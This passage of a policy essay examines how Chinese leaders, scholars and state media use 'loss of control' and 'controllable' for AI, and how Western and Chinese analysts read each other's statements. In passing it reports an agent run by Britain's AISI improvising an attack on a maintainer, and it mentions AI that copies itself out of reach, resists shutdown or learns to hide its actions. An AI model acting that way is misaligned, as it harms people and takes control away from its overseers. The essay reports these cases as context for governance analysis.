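The most original part of the entry borrows two tests from international law. Courts developed them to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group it supports. A state has "overall control" of a group if it finances, trains, equips or supports the group and also helps organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" is harder to prove because it requires evidence that the state directly ordered the particular act. Li proposes replacing the armed group in these definitions with "the AI system".

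The July 2026 attack suits the two tests because the agent's operator, Britain's AISI, was a state body. AISI gave the agent its tools, internet access and task, so it arguably had overall control throughout. But it never ordered an attack on the maintainer, so it did not have effective control of that act and, by that test, had lost control as soon as the agent improvised.

Both tests are useful, but they were designed to decide who is to blame and are poor at establishing whether anyone could have stopped the agent. A developer that equipped and directed a system could pass the overall control test even after the system had copied itself out of reach. A careful operator who lets an agent choose its own steps would fail the effective control test, even if the operator could shut the agent down at any time. Li's substitution also changes only the controlled party. The controller in both definitions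 is still a state, although companies operate most AI.

### Other uses of the word

Chinese scientists wrote about runaway AI before diplomats did. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traces the dangers of AI with humanlike general abilities to three sources: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability over autonomous consciousness". The paper proposes assessing such a system by its abilities, motives and behaviour, and limiting its basic values while it is still in the laboratory. The last author, Gao Wen, had lectured the Politburo on AI at its October 2018 study session.

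The paper appeared in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, in a set of studies on the "safety and independent-and-controllable development" (安全与自主可控发展) of new-generation AI. The academy had funded the work through a consulting project with the same title. In that title, 自主可控 describes the technology China wants, which is independent of foreigners and controllable. The paper uses the same characters in 自主意识的不可控性 to describe what the scientists fear, a machine with an independent consciousness that is not controllable. English can blur the two meanings, as it did with the April 2025 readout. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* translates 自主可控 as "self-controlled", which could also describe the machine that Gao and colleagues feared.

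失控 can also include political risks. In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, Weng (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, argues that China should prepare for an AI "Chernobyl". Weng's review of earlier research groups three worries under 技术失控 ("technology out of control") without explaining why they belong together. They are the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that AI might improve itself faster than people can control, an example from Dario Amodei and others of a cleaning robot that pursues its reward in ways its designers never intended, and a Chinese legal scholar's warning that ChatGPT and other foreign systems could carry ideological infiltration into China and violate its digital sovereignty.

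Weng's remedies show alarm about the first kind. Weng argues that planners should treat the worst case as certain, however small its probability. Critical systems would need physical cut-offs that do not depend on their own software, and AI would carry a built-in rule to destroy itself if control is lost (失控即自毁). Any model that can write code by itself would have its thinking audited every month, a requirement that today would cover almost every well-known chatbot. Weng also suggests keeping a group of people entirely away from AI so that no machine can learn how they think, modelled on the strategists in Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels who tell nobody their plans. A national social science fund supported the research, but it is a student's paper, and no regulator has taken up the self-destruction rule.

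China's military uses the word 失控 to accuse others. In March 2026 a reporter asked the defence ministry about Washington's demand that American companies let the armed forces use their AI without restriction. According to the ministry's *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, its spokesman, Jiang Bin, replied that giving algorithms power over life and death could lead to 技术失控, which the ministry translated as "technological runaway", and make the disaster in the film *The Terminator* come true. The English version also says that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, a commitment missing from the Chinese answer printed beside it. Jiang may well believe the warning, but he was also using it to criticise an opponent.

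### Do the leaders believe it?

A speech to foreign guests is weak evidence of what a government fears, since the government may simply want to look responsible. What leaders tell their own officials is stronger evidence. On 20 January 2026, Xi spoke to the heads of provinces and ministries at the Central Party School. He compared AI with the steam engine and electricity, then said it must not "spiral out of control", The Star reported. Four days later, Xinhua published an account of the speech in which the trade-off between developing AI and keeping it secure "featured prominently", according to Trivium China, a firm that tracks Chinese policy.

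AI was one of many topics that day. *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, printed the speech at the end of April, and the text opens with the political value of five-year plans. Ten days after that meeting, the Politburo held a separate study session on the industries of the future. The risks CSIS picks out in its summary of that session are commercial, such as long development times and uncertain markets.

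Xi sounded more worried on 8 July, when he told a gathering of Chinese scientists that AI's effect as a "double-edged sword" was becoming increasingly evident. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a move from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". That is plausible but rests on the phrase "increasingly evident", since Zhang Jun had already called AI a double-edged sword three years earlier. Xi did not specify which harms had become more evident.

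A week later *Qiushi* published *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool"; Wen Ping, 2026), which suggests one answer. Wen Ping is a pen name used for commentary, so the essay carries more institutional weight than a signed opinion. Wen worries that people will stop exercising their own judgment and submit to the output of algorithms, and that workers will become appendages to data labelling. The deeper danger, Wen argues, is that AI will decide who gets information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people can neither understand nor question how it works. In response, Wen cites Marx, for whom the machine extends human powers and should not dominate people, and Confucius's remark that a gentleman is not a utensil.

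Wen fears that people will gradually hand over their judgment to AI, which can happen even with perfectly obedient software. The essay doesn't discuss systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown, and the term 失控 doesn't appear. To address his concern, Wen proposes ethics reviews, accountable companies, and better public understanding of algorithms. Two days later in Shanghai, Xi called AI a "trusted tool", and a Party official who had just read *Qiushi* could easily have taken "always under human control" to mean that people should not let machines think for them. Wen's complaint about unaccountable algorithms would apply equally to those the state runs, which the essay doesn't discuss.

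State media explained the speech in a similar way. The academic Zhu Konglin told the People's Daily (2026) on 22 July that AI was turning from a tool that follows instructions into a machine that makes decisions, with outputs people cannot fully predict. Zhu's red line was that AI must serve people and never dominate them. The interview covers both unpredictable machines and people's fear of being replaced, and most of its practical examples are about living and working with AI.

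Chinese leaders have heard the stronger version of the fear. Gao Wen lectured the Politburo in 2018, but that was three years before the paper on general AI, and the lecture doesn't show that the leaders were persuaded. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at the April 2025 session, where Xi spoke of "unprecedented" risks. A *People's Daily* commentator interviewed Zeng Yi on why superintelligence should be slowed down, and *China Daily* published the conversation in February 2026 under the headline "Better slow than sorry". An editor at a Party newspaper would be unlikely to publish it if the leadership considered the subject absurd. However, Geopolitechs wrote in September 2025 that much of the academic debate on AI governance seemed to have limited influence on policy.

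The Party has long controlled information, companies and public order, so it also has its own reasons to dislike a technology that nobody can control. Sheehan and Singer say one of its fears is that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". They also think TC260 wrote version 2.0 mainly for a domestic audience, because the CAC released it during China's cybersecurity week, a few days before the UN's annual gathering, and took something else to the UN. Both points make it less likely that the warnings are only for show.

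China's rules, however, suggest that its leaders do not rank runaway AI among their most urgent problems. If they did, one would expect them to require tests for dangerous abilities, register the most capable models, and regulate models that companies use only in-house. TC260 has suggested versions of the first two, but neither is compulsory. Binding rules have mostly addressed the Party's concern with political content, while autonomous systems are covered by expert ethics reviews for some research and a set of policy opinions on agents. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing currently gives more weight to development than to risk, in both its actions and its statements.

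The research funding clearly tied to this fear is also modest. The engineering academy's project and the social science grant behind Weng's paper both paid for recommendations. Neither paid for laboratory tests that repeatedly try to shut models down under hostile conditions, which a government would need to fund to learn whether its companies' models would resist.

Still, TC260's advice has led to standards before. Within four months of version 1.0, it had drafted a list of the technical standards needed to implement the Framework, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect within a year. A standard for grading AI risks by intelligence, use and scale could be adopted in the same way, and regulators could then attach duties to the higher grades.

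A general AI law would be the other opportunity to address loss of control (失控). *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, says China has committed to drafting one. The essay says people's long-term worries include a loss of control in which AI weakens human autonomy or even comes to dominate people. It also warns the drafters against being led by "risk anxiety" and argues that they should fit each rule to what a system can actually do.

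## How do Western readers interpret Chinese statements about control?

Western analysts, working from largely the same documents, have reached at least four conclusions about what Chinese officials want when they ask for controllable AI. Officials might want the Party to control information, Chinese firms to supply the technology, people to be able to stop any machine, or China to look like a responsible leader now that its models have nearly caught up. Many analysts accept more than one of these explanations and disagree mostly about which matters most.

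### Control of information

In summer 2025, Alex Colville argued in China Media Project against a growing belief that China and the West were converging on AI safety. He named Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Singer had seen a "strong similarity" between international thinking about catastrophic risks and the December 2024 pledge, in which Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei proposed a system for testing models.

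Colville notes that ten of the 17 signatories had helped write the national standard on generative AI. The standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so these companies knew what 安全 ("safety" or "security") would mean in it when they signed. One of the main drafting bodies also helped produce sample test questions that treat campaigning for human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as a possible form of "terrorism and extremism".

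Colville then asked Chinese models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. All three praised the government, but only Alibaba's Qwen named any programmes. Colville reached DeepSeek's model through an outside provider, so the restriction is probably in the model and not only in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports for the Asia Society on the Shanghai conference, partly supports Colville. Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and information control. Graylin also found that loss of control was largely absent from the priorities of Chinese AI labs, which treated safety as complying with the rules.

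This is strong evidence about the rules for public chatbots, but weaker evidence about what "controllable" means elsewhere. A company can help write a censorship standard and also worry about models that copy themselves. Colville showed that the same people worked on both subjects, but that doesn't establish what they meant by 安全 each time. Censorship also can't explain TC260's principle about preventing a loss of control that threatens human survival.

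In *AI Under Heaven—01*, an Australian Strategic Policy Institute newsletter, Colville argues that Western terms can acquire political meanings in Chinese. This advice is useful even to readers who reject Colville's conclusion. When Xi Jinping endorsed 开源开放 ("open source and openness") in July 2026, the Wall Street Journal took him to mean open-source AI models. But the slogan goes back to the 2017 AI plan, and Xinhua had applied it to AI chip design in March. Readers should be just as careful with "loss of control" in English translations, since the Chinese term 失控 can also refer to terrorists learning how to build weapons.

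### Chinese suppliers

The trade dispute of 2014 and 2015 gave foreign companies good reason to suspect that "controllable" meant "Chinese", and the April 2025 readout of Xi's remarks gave them further reason. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, wrote in DigiChina's forum on the readout that Xi's call for an "independent and controllable" (自主可控) foundation for AI was a direct response to an existential threat. In his view, Chinese leaders feared falling behind while the United States tried to cut China off from global AI development.

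Two other contributors to the forum, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, discussed a different phrase in the same readout, "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). They work for Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety. They pointed out that the phrase appeared in a whole paragraph on safety, while documents at this level often give the subject only a sentence or two. They also found mechanisms like the monitoring, warning and emergency response that Xi listed in both the 2021 ethics norms and a February 2025 revision of the National Emergency Response Plan. Xi's list therefore seems to come from emergency management rather than industrial policy.

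Triolo was right about one phrase, and Wagner and Zhou about the other. In the same forum, Kevin Neville nearly treated the two phrases as one by listing "controllability" with "self-reliance" as signs of pressure from American chip controls.

Xi used neither 自主可控 nor 自主 in his July 2026 speech in Shanghai. He was inviting other countries to adopt Chinese AI, and a government that seriously applied 自主可控 to itself would have to decline. He did raise his worry about access to technology, but as a complaint about other countries' use of "national security".

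### A shared fear of runaway AI

The April 2026 version of MIRI's memo on China relied partly on an Economist report that Xi took the concerns of "doomers" seriously. In July MIRI dropped that report and opened with Xi's own words from his Shanghai speech. This was an improvement because anyone can check the quotation.

All the quoted words are in the official English text, but MIRI combines three separate passages into one paragraph, in the reverse of the order Xi spoke them.

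| What MIRI quotes | Where it comes in the speech | What Xi says around it |
|---|---|---|
| Measures to "forestall loss of control" | Closing paragraph | AI must serve humanity, and oversight must be "precise and effective" |
| "A consensus-based global governance framework" | Fourth proposal | Countries should coordinate development strategies and technical standards, respect the UN's role and help poorer countries |
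| Laws, monitoring, warning and response, so that AI is "always under human control" | Second proposal | Countries should oppose overstretching national security and putting one country's security above others' |

MIRI uses an ellipsis in the closing passage to omit two other tasks that Xi sets alongside preventing loss of control. The omission does little harm, though one of the tasks is a little awkward for MIRI. In the Chinese text, Xi asks regulators to judge accurately the 尺度 of their oversight, meaning how far it should go, which a Chinese official could read as a warning against regulating too much. MIRI could hardly have known this from the English translation, "precise and effective".

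In one respect, the shortened quotation is closer to the Chinese than the full English translation is, because the ellipsis puts AI's "staggering speed" next to loss of control. This happens to restore the link that the official translators dropped.

Placing the fourth proposal between the other two changes the meaning more. In MIRI's paragraph, Xi seems to want a global framework for keeping AI under control. In the speech, the framework is supposed to align countries' AI development plans, rules and technical standards, and to make AI "better benefit humanity". Safety could be part of it, but Xi doesn't mention control there. He also had an institution to promote, since 29 countries had founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai the day before.

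The last omission is the most important. MIRI stops at the words "always under human control", just before Xi says "in the meantime" and objects to overstretching national security. The Associated Press report *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) mentions the objection in its headline and first sentence.

Leaving out the objection does not really change what Xi said about human control, because the preceding sentence is complete without it and a government can want both things. It does change what a reader would conclude about coordination, the memo's subject, because Xi presents control over AI and an end to some American restrictions as parts of one proposal. An American negotiator who had read only the memo would expect a partner with the same fear, and might be surprised when the partner raised export controls in the first hour. An agreement that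 limited who could own large numbers of advanced chips would be especially hard to reconcile with the objection.

MIRI also introduces the quotations by saying Xi warned that AI could "escape human control". Xi said 失控 and did not explain what he meant by it. MIRI's interpretation is probably correct, but MIRI presents it as what he said.

The memo's other evidence of the same fear is weaker. Among the statements it quotes from Chinese leaders and diplomats, only Xi's speech and Zhang Jun's 2023 remarks at the UN clearly concern AI that people can't control. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos about reckless competition between countries, and Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework. The plainest warnings of catastrophe come from scientists such as Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, who don't set policy.

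### Does later evidence support MIRI?

In September 2026, two months after the memo, China's standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. The preface opens by copying a long sentence from Xi's speech almost word for word. It takes the heading of his second proposal, on risk awareness and keeping AI "secure and controllable" (安全可控), as a guiding principle. It also says that AI is showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control (掌控).

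So the experts who turn Xi's phrases into technical advice connect "secure and controllable" with AI that its developers can no longer control. This supports MIRI's interpretation better than most of the memo's quotations do. However, the same document calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and like its predecessors, it is only advice.

In DigiChina's April 2025 forum, Helen Toner of CSET took the choice of Zheng Nanning to lecture the Politburo as a sign that its members were not especially interested in recent AI developments, because Zheng was an old-school computer vision researcher. Three months later, Zheng warned of loss of control from AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's Shanghai conference. Nobody outside the Politburo knows whether he had raised this in April, but in this case his research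 field was a poor guide to his concerns.

The best reply to MIRI is that CAICT, the Chinese government's telecommunications research institute, ranks loss of control below data leaks from chatbots. In November 2025 it ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, it put loss of control in a "medium-low" group because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely to happen soon. CAICT also noted that foreign safety tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

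CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation, and its ranking is now a year old, which is a long time in this field. By September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* had reported in a headline that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks. A government institute can still believe in the danger and rank it below customer-service bots that leak data, though MIRI would consider that ranking disastrous.

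### The DigiChina forum and the leadership reading

In DigiChina's July 2026 forum, five specialists wrote about Xi's speech. Rebecca Arcesati warned most directly against reading too much into it. Arcesati wrote that "control" in Chinese policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The new element was 失控 ("loss of control"), which Arcesati took to mean AI systems misbehaving. But neither the speech nor other signals from Beijing make clear that Chinese leaders worry about alignment as the international AI safety community understands it.

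Arcesati thought it was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. That claim may be slightly too strong, given Xi's January warning to provincial leaders.

Arcesati found one possible sign of concern about how models are built, in Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Kristy Loke, in the Asia Society collection by Graylin and colleagues, translates the phrase as risks "internal" and "external" to AI systems, and sees an overlap with Western worries about misaligned models and misuse. But if Xi was using TC260's categories, the worry about misaligned models, which Loke places under "internal", belongs with the derived (衍生) risks. TC260's September framework makes the connection with Xi's speech more likely, because its English table of contents now translates 衍生 as "secondary", as Xi's translators did.

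The forum's other contributors were more interested in what would follow. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies could publish. Samm Sacks, who attended the conference, heard experts discuss whether AI agents should be legally liable and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers so that they could be monitored for as long as they were in use. Johanna Costigan pointed out that much of the speech was not aimed at Washington. Leaders of countries without frontier AI companies had more reason to listen to Xi's promises of training, shared technology and respect for their cultures. Costigan doubted that this respect would extend to Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data to reduce its dependence on Chinese models.

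Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, attributed the speech's emphasis on safety to the progress of Chinese models. When those models lagged, Lu argued, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that Chinese models are near the frontier, China can't lead credibly on AI without addressing concerns that other countries share. Lu mentioned the more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state who had signed a call for international "red lines". Companies that want foreign customers have an interest in reassuring people like them.

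Other evidence fits this reading. Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on the eve of Xi's speech. That month, according to ASPI, Britain's AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by as little as four months. Both open models it tested were Chinese. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) describes how the event grew from a showcase for domestic policy into a platform for China's global ambitions. The Leiden scholar Rogier Creemers also thinks China hopes to win support in the Global South, according to *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026).

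The dates are a problem for this explanation. Zhang Jun called for a stop button at the Security Council in July 2023, when few people thought Chinese models were close to the best. A year later, the Party's Central Committee called for systems to oversee AI safety, months before DeepSeek surprised American investors. Lu could reply that Zhang was also addressing foreigners, and that only the emphasis has changed.

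The timing of the shift in Chinese statements can't show whether the concern is sincere, because more capable models are also more dangerous. A government that feared losing control would become more worried as its own companies approached the frontier, so its speeches would change at the same time as those of a government that only wanted to look responsible. Lu doesn't claim to know whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and points out that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models. Strict and costly tests for those models, including ones that foreigners never see, would be much harder to explain as public relations.

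### How political control and technical safety fit in one document

Sheehan and Singer argue that the Party can care about both censorship and runaway AI. Their October 2025 analysis of TC260's second framework describes the Party's focus on "information content risks" as unwavering, but shows that the same document also warns about biological and nuclear weapons, lost jobs and AI that people can't control. Colville had portrayed the pair as optimists about convergence a few months earlier, but their view of the Party's focus on content is close to Colville's.

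Covering political content and other AI dangers in one framework is less strange than it seems in English. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates what chatbots may say, also guided the work on the framework. The framework sorts nearly thirty risks into categories and pairs them with technical countermeasures, so new risks can be added without removing old ones. Some of the methods also work for both kinds of risk. A developer who already filters politically forbidden text out of training data can use similar filters to remove instructions for making nerve gas, as the framework recommends. Testers who ask a chatbot thousands of political questions every month already have at least some of the staff and routines they would need to test it for other risks.

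The motives overlap too because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, AI beyond human control is also beyond the Party's. To the Party, a chatbot that spreads forbidden ideas and an agent that copies itself to a foreign server are both things it cannot control, though a Western researcher would normally call the first one free speech.

They acknowledge that a list of almost thirty risks doesn't show which ones matter when money or time is short. They expect political content to remain the main driver of binding rules. Someone who predicted new regulations from Colville's article alone would have done quite well so far, but would have had little warning of the appendix on managing the risks of AI agents that TC260 produced in September.

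The two concerns can also conflict. An independent laboratory looking for dangerous behaviour in a model needs freedom to publish embarrassing results, and a censor may block them. Sheehan and Singer don't discuss this case, but they note that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind the American one. Graylin found that Chinese labs considered existing constraints burdensome.

### What each mistake costs

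Readers who assume "controllable" always refers to a shared fear of runaway AI may expect agreement where there is none. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) quotes an analyst, Hart, who says Beijing used the talks held under the Biden administration mainly to gather information about the United States and often sent foreign ministry officials without technical expertise. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, thinks the long-term dangers will require cooperation but that China has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety.

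If Washington relaxed some chip controls in return for a joint promise to keep AI "safe and controllable", China would have the chips, and each government could claim to have kept the promise, China by pointing to its chatbot rules. The United States would also have endorsed a phrase that Chinese regulators use to justify censorship. Graylin and colleagues include a version of this objection, that cooperation on China's terms could lend legitimacy to norms of content control that the United States opposes.

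The opposite mistake is to hear only censorship or trade protection in Chinese statements. Readers who do so have no reason to send engineers to Shanghai, and their mistake is harder to notice because nobody records the meetings that didn't happen. Yet several of Graylin's Chinese contacts, without prompting, supported an international standard for safety evaluation modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Participants in one session also proposed a common vocabulary for reporting AI incidents, citing as precedent the 1972 agreement by which the American and Soviet navies reduced the risk of collisions at sea while remaining enemies.

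Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to fail, and would rather discuss criminals and terrorists who misuse AI for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. This is reasonable advice, but Graylin also found that Chinese regulators paid comparatively little attention to weapons misuse, so that subject may not be much easier. Triolo, who attended the same conference, thought Chinese views on safety had changed greatly in a year. A leading AI safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

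Triolo's best example is the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It trains its own large models, runs a widely used system for testing other developers' models, and treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. A British or American institute that assumed "safety" meant only censorship would overlook a laboratory that does work much like its own. But as far as Triolo could establish, the laboratory has no legal power to demand an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, and the regulator has no obligation to act on the laboratory's findings.

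## How do Chinese readers interpret Western warnings about loss of control?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the development of their most capable models, to allow more time to manage the risks. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the idea. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, act against smugglers, and restrict remote Chinese access to foreign data centres. Within a week Chinese officials, commentators, executives and engineers had responded. Few denied that AI could escape human control. They mostly argued about why Americans were raising the subject and who would bear the burden of the remedy.

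### A "Cold War script"

The day after the essay appeared, Huanqiu, the Chinese-language sister of the state-run Global Times, called it a "Cold War script" (冷战剧本). The commentator objected mainly to the order of the steps. Amodei wanted to cut off China's chips and equipment, stop Chinese firms learning from American models and widen America's lead before negotiating a joint slowdown, with conditions. A Chinese official who accepted would be agreeing to slow down just when China was furthest behind.

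The same commentator accepted that AI's rapid progress had brought a danger of 技术失控 ("technology out of control"), and called it a problem for all of humanity. The commentator then used that danger to argue against Amodei. Because China is one of the largest and most open suppliers of AI, the argument went, excluding it would raise the costs of trial and error and the "risks of loss of control", in the translation published in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Here 失控 refers to the world's development of AI going out of control, rather than to a particular system that nobody can stop.

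In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang found a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei admits that slowing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation, yet says his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, telecoms expert Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to slow while it keeps going.

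The official response was easy to misread in English. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fear-mongering", in the English wording that Qi quotes. That sounds like a dismissal of warnings about AI, but in Chinese Guo objected to 散播各种威胁叙事, "spreading threat narratives of all kinds". According to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, the reporter had asked about American companies that called China's AI a threat to the United States, but Xinhua records a question about the calls by Amodei, Altman and Musk to slow down. Chinese state media had been using "threat narrative" for claims about China since at least March 2025, as in Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025). So Guo was probably rejecting the idea that Chinese AI endangers Americans, without addressing whether AI endangers everyone.

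Stan also reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" of American technological hegemony. According to China News Service, the ministry's spokesperson had used nearly the same words on 9 September, three days before the essay. The spokesperson was discussing a notice in which three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training models on the outputs of stronger American ones. The spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and accused Washington of tying a few companies' interests to national security. The quotation probably comes from that dispute over competition, so it is weak evidence of how officials view runaway AI.

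### Has Washington "overstretched" security?

Xi Jinping's objection to "overstretching" national security, which he repeated in Shanghai in July 2026, has a serious argument behind it. A government may reasonably refuse to sell a few goods that bear directly on its security, and the Biden administration described its controls that way, as a "small yard" with a "high fence". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai traces how the controls expanded to cover chips, manufacturing equipment, software and high-bandwidth memory, until they targeted the whole process by which China builds frontier AI. At that point China can't satisfy the security concern by behaving better, because the concern is that China has the capability at all.

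In a 2025 Huanqiu opinion piece, *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to keep a firm hold on the initiative in AI governance"), Zhang Xin connects this complaint to loss of control. Zhang lists the risks of AI, from algorithmic bias and deepfakes to 技术失控 (loss of control over technology), and says they could threaten national security and the international order. In the next sentence, Zhang blames certain Western countries, saying their technology blockades and "small yard, high fence" policies have added to the uncertainty and the safety risks.

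Li Yan heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. Many of the premises in Li's *智能新时代，缘何固守博弈旧思维？* ("Why cling to old rivalries in a new age of intelligence?", 2026) could come from a Western safety researcher. Li writes that AI agents now break down tasks and choose tools on their own, and show abilities that their developers can't fully explain. Li also argues that no single country can foresee or control what comes next, and that deepfakes, automated attacks, mistakes by autonomous systems and the potential loss of control of general AI (通用智能潜在失控) all cross borders. Li concludes that barriers can delay the spread of technology but can't stop it, and that rival blocs with separate rules make the risks worse.

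Suppose an American laboratory discovers that a training method teaches models to hide what they do. If American and Chinese researchers have stopped talking, a Chinese laboratory may learn this only by making the same mistake. This is a good argument against secrecy about safety but a weaker one against chip controls, because a country can publish its safety findings and still refuse to sell chips. Someone frightened of runaway AI might even welcome having fewer laboratories able to build the most powerful systems. But the restrictions have spurred China to develop its own technology, as Ng and Chan note, so any delay they cause may not last.

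China also defines security broadly. An American official could say that the catch-all clause in the 2017 draft rules on network products and the decision to block the takeover of Manus both stretch the idea of security too far.

The objection is strongest against a decision Washington made in June 2026, when it cited national security and demanded that Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), published in China Daily, Anthropic had no practical way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide. The article compares the demand to Cold War tactics. A rule based on nationality might hinder foreign spies and hackers, but it does very little about loss of control, since an agent can misbehave regardless of its user's nationality.

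### Good for business, or too far away to see

Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times why an AI company might exaggerate. Liu said that once people believe AI will decide the fate of nations, its maker stops being an ordinary company and becomes "strategic infrastructure", which makes it more important to policymakers, raises barriers to competitors and increases its valuation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic has a more specific motive, because cheap Chinese open-source models threaten its business. The article also quotes American and British media with similar suspicions, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for possible stock market listings.

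Some Chinese engineers are angrier. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code that helps DeepSeek's models run fast, posted a blog essay that went viral. Liu imagined two futures, communism or the corporate-dominated city of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*. He didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply, and he compared Anthropic controlling the best AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. In the ChinaTalk article *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) calls the comparison abhorrent but reports overwhelming support for the post in China's online tech communities. Liu also fears a problem of control, but his worry is who will have it, which Western definitions of loss of control mostly leave open.

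Irene Zhang thinks Chinese analysts often miss the sincerity of American beliefs because they look for explanations in balance sheets and opinion polls. At a machine learning conference in Seoul, she explained to a Chinese attendee that Amodei believes democracies are better than autocracies and AI will bring enormous power, so democracies must stay ahead. The attendee could hardly believe there was nothing else to it. The difference matters in practice because a commercial deal might satisfy Amodei if he only wanted to protect Anthropic's revenue, but not if he means what he writes.

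Other Chinese sceptics think the warnings may be honest but concern something they can't yet observe. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, told reporters in September that American laboratories have so much computing power that only they know how advanced their models are. He said they may perceive risks that Chinese developers cannot, so Chinese developers may need to "speed up their pace" until they can feel those risks too. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports these remarks and adds that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab agreed that Americans might be seeing more dangerous things. Xu also asked for a balance between development and risk. But his remedy is to approach the danger to study it, and Huawei sells AI computing systems, so the suspicion about commercial motives applies to him too.

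Xu's explanation is hard to reconcile with the Global Times one. Qi cites a Stanford index that puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, and treats American calls to slow down as a sign of nervousness. With a gap that small, Chinese developers should be encountering many of the same dangers, and if the gap is large enough to keep them from seeing those dangers, American companies have less reason to be nervous. Both claims can be true only if American laboratories have much stronger models that they haven't released, which is roughly what Xu suspects.

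Several specialists interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) offer reasons why the danger might seem remote. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says Americans ask of every new result whether human-level AI is close, while China's political leaders haven't started from the conclusion that it is. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks Chinese laboratories are more ambitious than most people believe, but see themselves as fast followers who can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. That plan depends on Americans publishing the work and Chinese developers being willing to use it.

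Some in China also see slowing down as a safety risk in itself. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled one analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes this phrase as common in Party circles. Someone who believes it would interpret an American request to slow down as a request to become less secure.

Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, took a similar line at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026. Gao said that "development is paramount" and that a country shouldn't restrict AI over "one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the remarks from the South China Morning Post. Gao's 2021 paper warned of an uncontrollable machine consciousness, but the two positions are compatible, because the paper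 proposed building limits into systems in the laboratory, and Gao still wants regulation to make AI trustworthy. However, Gao offers little guidance on what to do if those limits don't work.

### Scientists who accept the warnings

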